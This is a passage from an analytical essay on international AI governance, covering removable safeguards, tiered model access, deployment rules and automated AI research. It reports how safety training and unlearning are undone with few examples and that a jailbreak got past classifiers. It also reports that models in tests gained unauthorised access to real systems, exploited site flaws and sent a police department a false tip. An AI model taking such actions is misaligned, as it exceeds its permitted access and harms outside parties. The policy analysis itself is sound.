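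Other researchers then reversed most of this apparent denaturing. Łucki and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), recovered most of the lost ability with ten training examples. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied current unlearning methods and then recovered 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) undid the best methods within 16 steps of further training, each a small update to the weights. The methods had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it.

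Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive this kind of retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks while training a model so that it would learn to keep its safeguards. In their tests, the safeguards held for hundreds of retraining steps. But Qi and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the attack defeated both this method and another. An attacker with the weights can keep trying in private for as long as it likes, and may find an attack that the developer didn't think to test.

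The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. To filter the data for some of these models, they used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might help with biological weapons, then used a small AI model to select which of those to discard. Filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

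They then tried to teach the filtered models what was missing. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. That is as much text as about 2,000 books, and collecting it takes some effort. The computing is trivial, however. By the usual formula, the training takes

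6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

which one H100 can do in under nine hours.

| Safeguard | Effort to undo it |
|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse | A few dozen examples, in minutes |
| Unlearning | As few as ten examples, or 16 steps |
| Tamper-resistant training | Hundreds of steps in the original tests, less in some later ones |
| Filtered training data | More than 300 million tokens and about nine hours on one H100 |
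| Denatured uranium, as estimated in 1946 | One to three years, mostly to build separation plants |

The figure for filtering is a minimum, because the models were still resistant when the experiment ended. The maximum is the compute an attacker would need to train an equivalent model on unfiltered data. At this size, that would take 100 H100s about a week. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, it would take tens of thousands of chips for months. Filtering could therefore delay an attacker much longer for a large model than for a small one, unless there is a way to restore the knowledge with less compute, as there was with unlearning. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

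Later results suggest, encouragingly, that filtering works better as models get bigger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. The largest filtered model had fewer than 2 billion weights, though, so the trend would have to continue to much larger sizes to apply to the leading models.

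Even perfect filtering of the training data would not remove every dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A capable enough model might also work out some of the missing information for itself. And filtering suits biology better than hacking, because the skill needed to attack a program is largely the skill needed to repair it, so a developer that filtered out material on attacks would also lose much of the model's ability to make repairs.

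Unlike enriched uranium, restored knowledge can also be copied. If one group restores it and posts the new weights, everyone else can download them within hours. An authority would have to assume that the most skilled attacker in the world would try to restore the knowledge, and that all other attackers would benefit.

An authority could test whether a powerful model can be made dangerous, and require it to pass before its weights are published. OpenAI ran such a test before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had filtered some hazardous biological material from their training data, and it then trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. These versions still fell short of OpenAI's own threshold for high risk. An authority would have to set the pass mark with future ways of making models dangerous in mind, because published weights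 cannot be withdrawn.

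## Deployment and use

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still refuse a request, close an account or switch the model off. An international authority could build on that power by leaving training to companies and controlling only how people use the finished models. Most of the benefits of AI and much of the harm arise from that use.

Suppose a hospital engineer asks a model whether a flaw in the appointment system would let an outsider read patients' records, and requests a short program that proves it. Security teams use such proofs to decide what to repair first. Someone planning to steal the records could type the same request and get the same program. The difference is who owns the system and what the user does with the answer, and an inspector who read the whole conversation might not learn either. The 1946 consultants wanted to take enrichment plants away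 from countries for much the same reason, but taking away every model that can find software flaws would also remove one of the best tools for repairing them.

### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose, because a ban on every dangerous chemical would also have covered those with legitimate uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water, but Syrian government forces have also dropped it on towns. Under the definition quoted by ASSET, a European research project, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, and this exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

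Inspectors can measure quantities even though they cannot see intentions. An ink maker that uses 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year but stores 200 tonnes would need to explain the excess, because thiodiglycol is also used to make mustard gas.

The convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. According to *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), the chemicals were chosen based on their toxicity, history of use in warfare and commercial value. Inspectors can also visit plants that make unlisted chemicals.

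| Group | Example | Peaceful use | What the convention requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Little or none | A country may hold one tonne of these chemicals in total, for purposes such as research or testing protective equipment |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Plants report more than 1 tonne a year and admit inspectors above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics | Plants report more than 30 tonnes a year and admit inspectors above 200 tonnes |
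| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Very wide | Plants report more than 200 tonnes a year and may have to admit inspectors |

The ban covers poisons even before they are added to the lists. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on any list. The members did not add Novichoks until November 2019, but using one as a weapon was already illegal.

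A ban of this kind takes a lot of checking. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to chemical plants and military sites. They can send samples to independent laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep that role, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The convention's confidentiality annex protects companies' secrets. A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

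*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares this system with the Biological Weapons Convention, which also bans a purpose but has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union belonged to that treaty but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the program. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method, partly to protect companies' secrets. Inspections do not guarantee compliance, however. Syria used chemical weapons while it was a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the other members suspended some of its rights.

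An AI treaty could easily ban activities by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but it would lack a good equivalent of the convention's "types and quantities" test, because a page of text might be all an attacker needs. The nearest substitute is probably the pattern of use. A company testing its own defences probes a limited set of machines, while someone who has a model probe 10,000 machines belonging to strangers would struggle to explain why. To see such patterns, inspectors would need access to customers' records, which are more private than a chemical plant's inventory.

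### One model under two names

Anthropic already divides use of its two most capable products by purpose. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

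The safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect particular kinds of request. In Fable 5, the first version, a request that set off a classifier went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of these requests were harmless.

For its Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic publishes two categories of blocked request that resemble the chemical schedules. One covers work with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, which even vetted users normally cannot do. The other covers work that defenders also need, such as exploiting a software flaw, and approved security professionals can do more of it. Anyone can use the generally available models to find flaws in their own source code, but the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Since October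 2026 the vetting programme has had three tiers of access, open only to paying customers.

Fable is not a safe product by the 1946 definition. Denaturing was supposed to change the fuel itself, but Fable has all of Mythos's abilities, and only Anthropic's classifiers keep users from some of them. Tiered access resembles how a pharmacy handles morphine, where the drug is the same for everyone and the pharmacist checks who is asking and why.

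A clever request can also get past a classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that one such trick led the US government to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and that Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the trick in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 69 tries. Real attempts are not independent, because the same wording may fail every time and Anthropic can close the account. But the 99% figure covers only this trick, and attackers will look for others.

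Stricter classifiers interrupt more honest users. Suppose they stop 5% of a million sessions, and one session in 10,000 is a real attack. Even if the classifiers caught all 100 attacks, the other 49,900 interruptions would affect innocent people. Safeguards can also lower a model's scores on ability tests. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

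The line between public and restricted use has moved quickly. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos model, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version less than three months later. The release may have been reasonable if the safeguards had improved enough, but Anthropic, which sold the model, also judged whether they had.

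CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that US officials had also begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. The administration's framework for reviewing models is officially voluntary, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The framework was still unpublished in October 2026, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

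### What an outside body could check

An international inspectorate could learn a lot about such a system without owning the model. It could send Fable thousands of harmless and harmful test requests and measure how often the classifiers err. It could also compare the list of Mythos customers with the published conditions for access. The tests should cover the whole service, including the weaker model that takes over when a classifier flags a request. paddo notes that in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 versions, every successful attack ran on that weaker model.

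Inspectors would find it harder to confirm that everybody else received the same service they tested. Anthropic runs the classifiers on servers it controls, and can change them or lift them for a chosen customer. If its home government ordered it to give a military agency unrestricted access, foreign inspectors might see no sign of this in their test results. They would need secure records of which classifiers ran on each request, and such records depend on the same immature technology as records of training. Inspectors also could not follow an answer after it left the server, so they would have to trust the vetted customer or investigate that customer separately.

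### Deployments that are easier to define

Some rules would avoid judging what users want. One could limit how many copies of a model run at once, because a thousand copies can search for software flaws in a thousand places. The number depends on the hardware:

copies = (number of chips × operations per second) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second for each copy)

Take the 32,000 H100s that could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Assume that the model uses 200 billion weights for each token, so each token takes 4 × 10^11 operations. Assume also that the chips run at 10% of their peak speed when generating text, or 10^14 operations per second, and that each copy writes 50 tokens a second. Then

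(32,000 × 10^14) ÷ (4 × 10^11 × 50) = 160,000 copies

Running around the clock, the copies would work as many hours as about 670,000 people with forty-hour weeks. This estimate is rough. If the model used 50 billion weights per token, the same chips could run 640,000 copies. Memory limits could reduce the number. If the model needed 40 chips to hold it, as Kimi K3 does, the cluster would have 800 groups of chips. If each group could keep track of only 50 long tasks at once, the cluster could run only 40,000 copies.

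Inspectors who know the number of chips can calculate the maximum number of copies, so a limit on copies amounts to a limit on chips. Such a limit would not distinguish a hacking campaign from a popular chatbot, which may need as many copies to answer its customers. It would also miss small operations, because a competent attacker might need only a few copies, and under the first set of assumptions five servers with eight chips each could run 200.

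A rule about network access would be more precise. The authority could require certain models to run on computers with no route to the internet, and inspectors could check the cables and firewall settings without reading any conversations. But many agents need the internet to be useful. A compromise might let a model read websites but not log in, submit forms or run commands on other people's machines. Even read-only access can cause problems, because a model may bypass a site's restrictions to reach data.

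Connections to dangerous equipment are probably the best candidates for international control. A treaty could ban connecting a general-purpose model to a weapon's firing controls. It could also require a person to approve each order when a model operates a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA strands to order. Both rules would apply to the connection itself, regardless of the owner's intentions, and would still allow nearly all other uses of AI.

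Bans on connecting AI models to weapons or DNA synthesisers are less convincing on the other tests. Governments do not usually show foreign inspectors the software in their missiles, and an engineer could remove a forbidden connection before a visit and restore it afterwards. DNA synthesisers in civilian laboratories are easier to inspect, but a model can still tell a person what to order and how to use it. A ban would stop fully automated work but not this kind of assistance, which is the main concern of people who warn that chatbots could help terrorists.

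All these rules also depend on the developer or another host running the model, so they would have little effect on models whose weights are public.

### Use before release

Developers run their newest models in tests and in their own daily work for months before releasing them to customers. Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed that unreleased models can also affect outsiders.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that several models, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before deployment. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A rule restricting network access during such tests would have been clear, but Anthropic would still have broken it by accident.

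In October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by US government agencies. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) lists exploiting basic software flaws to run commands, submitting forms and getting round restrictions on public data. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a homicide tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic told the agencies and the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that these actions happened in both tests and internal use, and that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

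Anthropic considered the October cases less severe than earlier ones, and nothing in them suggests great harm. They also come from a single company's account of itself, so they are little evidence of how often such things happen elsewhere. But they do weaken the idea that a model becomes dangerous at release. That idea fits misuse by customers, who need access to the model, much better than it fits the model's own mistakes, which can happen whenever the model is running and can reach the outside world.

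In September, a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) drew this conclusion. Its signatories, who include consumer groups and AI safety organisations, asked for independent examination of models before internal deployment as well as before release. A law requiring this would have to define when testing becomes deployment. An engineer who asks a half-trained model to repair some of the company's code is both testing the model and using it. One workable trigger might be the model's first connection to any system outside a sealed test environment, which inspectors could define without asking what the engineer intended.

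### Approval, recall and sector rules

The United States has no law that requires approval before an AI model is released. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The order gives officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

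*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals that would let the government block dangerous AI models. Under the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, a developer could not release an advanced model until a new regulator in the Commerce Department approved it. Independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal deployment as well as before release. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

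Releasing a model without a licence is an easy violation to recognise, so a licensing law does well on the first of the five tests. It is harder for the regulator to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough, and a wrong decision might be hard to reverse. Licensing only at release would also have missed the incidents of July and October. SAFE would cover internal deployment, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Anthropic moved from restricted access to a public version in less than three months, so the first models the law covered might be several generations ahead of today's.

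These bills would leave every other country to make its own decisions. China could have a model equal to one that the United States refused to license, and a foreign government would have to either trust an American approval or repeat the tests. Wasil and colleagues mention a proposal for an international body to certify national regulators. Countries would keep the power to approve models, and the body would check that they used it properly.

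European Union law goes further than United States law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself or through experts, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

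The European Commission acts for 27 countries, which makes it the closest thing yet to an international authority over deployment. Companies can release a model without its prior approval and answer its questions afterwards. This is faster for them, but a recall works only while the developer still controls the weights. The EU AI Act also excludes military and national security uses. It generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. A company can keep selling a model outside the EU after the Commission has ordered it off the European market.

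Regulators for particular industries assess specific products. A medicines regulator can require evidence that an AI system reads X-rays accurately, and an aviation regulator can require similar evidence for a system that helps pilots land. Neither has to decide whether a general-purpose model is dangerous. They also don't have to prove intent, since selling an unapproved medical device is a violation whatever the seller intends. Horowitz and Kahn prefer this kind of arrangement, in which international bodies would set common standards and nations would do almost everything else, including inspection and punishment.

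Common standards work best where someone needs permission to operate. Airlines need permission to land in other countries, so they have a reason to meet the standards. Attackers who break into a hospital's computers don't seek permission, and the hospital's government may have no power over the company whose model they used.

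## AI research

An authority that regulates training runs, weights or deployment needs to know which models are dangerous and how much compute it takes to make one. Research keeps changing both, so the authority might want to control research too. The 1946 plan reserved research on atomic explosives for its international authority and left nearly all other research free.

Separating dangerous from safe nuclear activities was plausible because most nuclear research had little to do with bombs. A biologist who traced radioactive iodine through a rat's thyroid learned nothing about setting off plutonium, and used far too little material to matter. In AI, improvements made for harmless purposes often work for dangerous ones, because developers train models of language, images and proteins with much the same methods.

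### What would count as dangerous

One candidate for control is research that makes training more efficient, because it lowers the compute needed to train a dangerous model and so makes any compute threshold less useful. But almost everyone who trains models does some of this research. Examples include an engineer speeding up a chip's use of its memory and a hospital working out how to train its X-ray model on one server instead of three.

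A narrower definition would cover only new architectures, or basic model designs, such as the Transformer. Its inventors, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French, so a panel looking for dangerous research that year would have seen it as work on translation.

The definition could instead cover AI systems that improve AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has language models propose programs and uses automatic tests to pick the best ones. It sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. It also found a better way to multiply certain small matrices, a problem in pure mathematics. Because the same system did both, an inspector would have to look at each problem it worked on.

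Safety research is the hardest to classify under all three definitions. In 2022 OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 on people's ratings of their answers so that they would follow instructions and produce less false or toxic text. The raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The project made the model safer and let a small model do the work of one more than a hundred times larger.

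| Research | More efficient training? | New architecture? | AI improving AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Transformer | Yes | Yes | No |
| InstructGPT | Yes, in effect | No | Partly, because a second model learned to predict the ratings and scored the answers |
| AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini | Yes | No | Yes |
| A hospital's automatic search for the best settings for an X-ray model | Yes | Possibly | Arguably |

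The hospital's project meets more of these definitions than the Transformer's inventors might have expected their own project to meet. An exemption for safety research would not help much, because every company would describe its work as safety research and inspectors would have to judge the company's motives. Without an exemption, a ban could stop tests like the one OpenAI ran before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, in which it deliberately made a version of the model as dangerous as it could.

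In 1947, Oppenheimer proposed forbidding only work that used significant quantities of nuclear fuel, which avoided the need to judge research by its subject. The AI equivalent would forbid experiments above a compute limit, whatever they were about, but it would miss a lot of important research. The larger of the two original Transformer models took about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can do in sixteen hours. A limit low enough to catch it would also catch many students' projects.

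A compute limit would still slow research down, mostly by making it harder to test ideas rather than to come up with them. Small experiments often fail to show whether an idea works in a large model, which is one reason companies spend so much compute on experiments.

### The precedent of virus research

The US government has spent more than a decade trying to separate dangerous virus research from useful work in the same laboratories. In 2011 two groups, in the Netherlands and Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus could cause a human pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape and cause one. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

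| Year | What the policy covered | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Extra review |
| 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals | A pause in new federal funding |
| 2017 | Work that makes a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more virulent | Review before funding |
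| 2024 | A longer list, together with pathogens of enhanced pandemic potential | One system of review for both |
| 2026 | Seven outcomes in any biological agent, if serious harm to society could follow | No federal funding |

The seven outcomes in the US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) closely follow the seven kinds of experiment from 2012. They include making an organism more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment. The main change is which organisms the policy covers. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones are based on the potential consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). A laboratory can check a list quickly, but a list misses any pathogen that nobody thought to include.

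Each definition misclassified some research. MERS does not infect ordinary mice, so some scientists adapted the virus to mice in order to test vaccines and drugs. The 2014 pause covered this work because adapting the virus could make it more harmful in a mammal. Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency later made exceptions for ten, five of them on MERS.

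By contrast, the NIH decided that a project in Wuhan did not need the special review for pandemic pathogens, because nobody had shown that the bat coronaviruses involved could infect people. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus became sicker than mice infected with the original, which was the kind of result the review was meant to anticipate. The NIH later said these viruses were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

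The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the White House ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

The policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review a second category, "potential" dangerous research, before the government will fund it. For example, a laboratory might grow tuberculosis bacteria in a new antibiotic to see how resistance develops. Because resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, the laboratory would have to decide whether the likely consequences are serious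 enough to put the project in either category.

Scientists are the first to judge whether their project is dangerous, and they confirm their judgement in writing. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous. If a funded project may be dangerous after all, the scientist must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. Agencies have 180 days, until January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. A 2025 order suspending federally funded work in the "potential" category stays in force until the guidance and the reviews are in place.

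Two features of the policy would work badly for AI. It works mainly through federal money, and the government concedes that it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work, but AI companies mostly pay for their own research. The policy also exempts purely computational research, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer, and the rules apply once a proposal includes making it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the exemption as an attempt to separate high-risk research from studies that use only technology. AI research is nearly all computational, so the same exemption would cover almost everything an AI authority wanted to control.

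### What an inspector could see

A company with 10,000 H100s for research could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, enough for 3,100 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each. Each experiment could run on 32 chips for nine days. An inspector could confirm that the chips were busy and that none of the experiments was a large training run. To learn whether any of them had tested a much better training method, the inspector would have to read and understand the code for all 3,100.

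Ideas and code leave even fewer traces. A better training method may take only a few pages to describe, and a researcher who changes jobs can remember it and use it elsewhere without copying a file. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a secret research programme, particularly a large one, but nobody can list everything its staff know.

Secrecy among researchers is an alternative to inspection. Hatz cites Katja Grace's 2015 study of Leó Szilárd, who urged fellow physicists, before the bomb existed, to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Hatz also cites Toby Ord, who concluded in 2022 that key ideas in AI would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay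 close behind.

### When AI does the research

In the most detailed outside assessment of AI research so far, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Between August and October 2026, a team equal to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

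The public report centres on an index that combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to such tests than its rivals' are. The tests are also weighted towards tasks with clear right answers, so the figures are less informative about messier work.

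METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". Its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are not public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential, and it removed estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. According to METR, the company wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable worry, and an international inspectorate would face it at every company it visited, because evidence that research has become dangerous may also help a rival do that research.

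Before METR reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capability work. The result would have helped anyone hoping to regulate the two separately.

Anthropic has its own threshold for AI speeding up AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) explains that the company meets it when it sees or expects its models improving as much in one year as they would in two without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the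 first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's whole research programme.

The threshold is still a poor model for a treaty. It compares actual progress with what progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe, and it can depend on a forecast that outsiders have not seen. Even people with access disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had done so by July. Zinner notes that the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of two, and that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold.

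### Less time to respond

Faster research shortens the warning time by bringing the danger closer and by making the evidence out of date sooner. The METR assessment took 11 weeks. At twice the old pace, a company makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in 22 weeks. The US government needed more than 14 months to replace its definition of dangerous virus research. If an AI authority took as long to revise a definition, at the doubled pace it would have to catch up with what used to be about two and a half years of research.

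Test scores also lag behind research, because developers test a model after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and added a week later that it had missed one in the past.

Outsiders can see even less of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company paused general release of new advanced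 models so that safety measures could keep up. The pause may well make Anthropic's customers safer, but it does not by itself stop the company from using new models in its own research, and it gives outsiders fewer models to judge by.

How much the acceleration will grow is in dispute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from more training compute and half from better methods. To double the total while compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so Cotra uses a simple model in which the two inputs matter equally:

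research output = √(researchers' work × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling output requires nine times the work. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the real speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. If better models speed up the researchers further, the gains could compound, and a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

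The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions. If AI had increased overall progress by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, then by the same calculation only about 3.2 times the work would be required. Another METR researcher, Kwa (2026), used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but noted that colleagues at METR disagree. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though this is weaker than evidence that the acceleration will happen.

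Still, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues have moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they expect that at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Before the METR assessment, the forecaster among them who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. If they are right, a treaty that took three years to negotiate, as the EU's AI Act did, would come too late to prevent it.

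Automated research might be easier to control than human research in one way, because an AI researcher needs chips for every thought, while a human scientist can think without a computer. The more of the research AI does, the more an authority could limit it by limiting chips. But inspectors would have trouble telling this work from customer service, since both are inference. A thief who stole the weights of such a model would also have a staff of automated researchers. By the rough calculation used earlier for deployment, five servers could run 200 copies.

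### Should the authority do research itself?

The 1946 consultants wanted their authority to do research because it could not guard against methods it did not understand. The same argument applies to AI, and the METR assessment supports it. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, although studying AI progress is their job. They changed their view after seeing internal data that Anthropic chose to share. An authority without its own experts and experiments would depend on companies in the same way. It might keep its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP for a year after someone had learned to get the same result with 10^24.

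The argument against letting the authority do its own research is that the research could create the danger it is meant to find. Critics of the bird flu experiments made this argument, and it applies more strongly to AI. Barnard and colleagues accepted that passing on nuclear knowledge could help a rival build a bomb sooner, but the rival would still have needed uranium. Someone who stole a better training method from an AI authority could use it on chips they already had. An authority with the best researchers, the most chips and no competitors would also be hard for others to check.

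Both arguments are sound, but they concern different kinds of research. An authority can learn much about where the line should be without building the world's most capable model. For example, every quarter it could try to use only 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train two years earlier. That would take about 320 H100s for 90 days. If it succeeded, it would know that the threshold was too high without having created any new ability.

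This would not reveal methods that companies keep secret, so the authority would also need staff inside the leading companies, with the right to see the kind of data that METR saw. A successful experiment would also give the authority a method for making a powerful model with a hundredth of the compute, which it would have to guard as carefully as the weights.

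## Proposals that draw the line for AI

Some researchers would forbid everyone from making more powerful AI. Others would allow only an international body to make it, or only countries and companies that follow international rules. The designers of any such system must decide which activities to ban or reserve, who may carry out the reserved ones, what everyone else may still do, how inspectors would detect violations, and who updates the restrictions as the technology changes.

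### A ban on large training runs

The most detailed proposal is MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its rules are meant to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, which the treaty defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues believe nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries would join.

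No inspector could tell whether a partly trained model would become superintelligent, so the draft draws the line using amounts of compute and numbers of chips.

| Limit | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10^22 FLOP in a training run | The developer must open its code and data to review, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |
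| More than 10^24 FLOP in any training run | Banned |
| More than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in one cluster | The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

Members would assume that anyone who trained above the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. The 1946 consultants treated a private uranium mine similarly. The rule does well on the first of the five tests.

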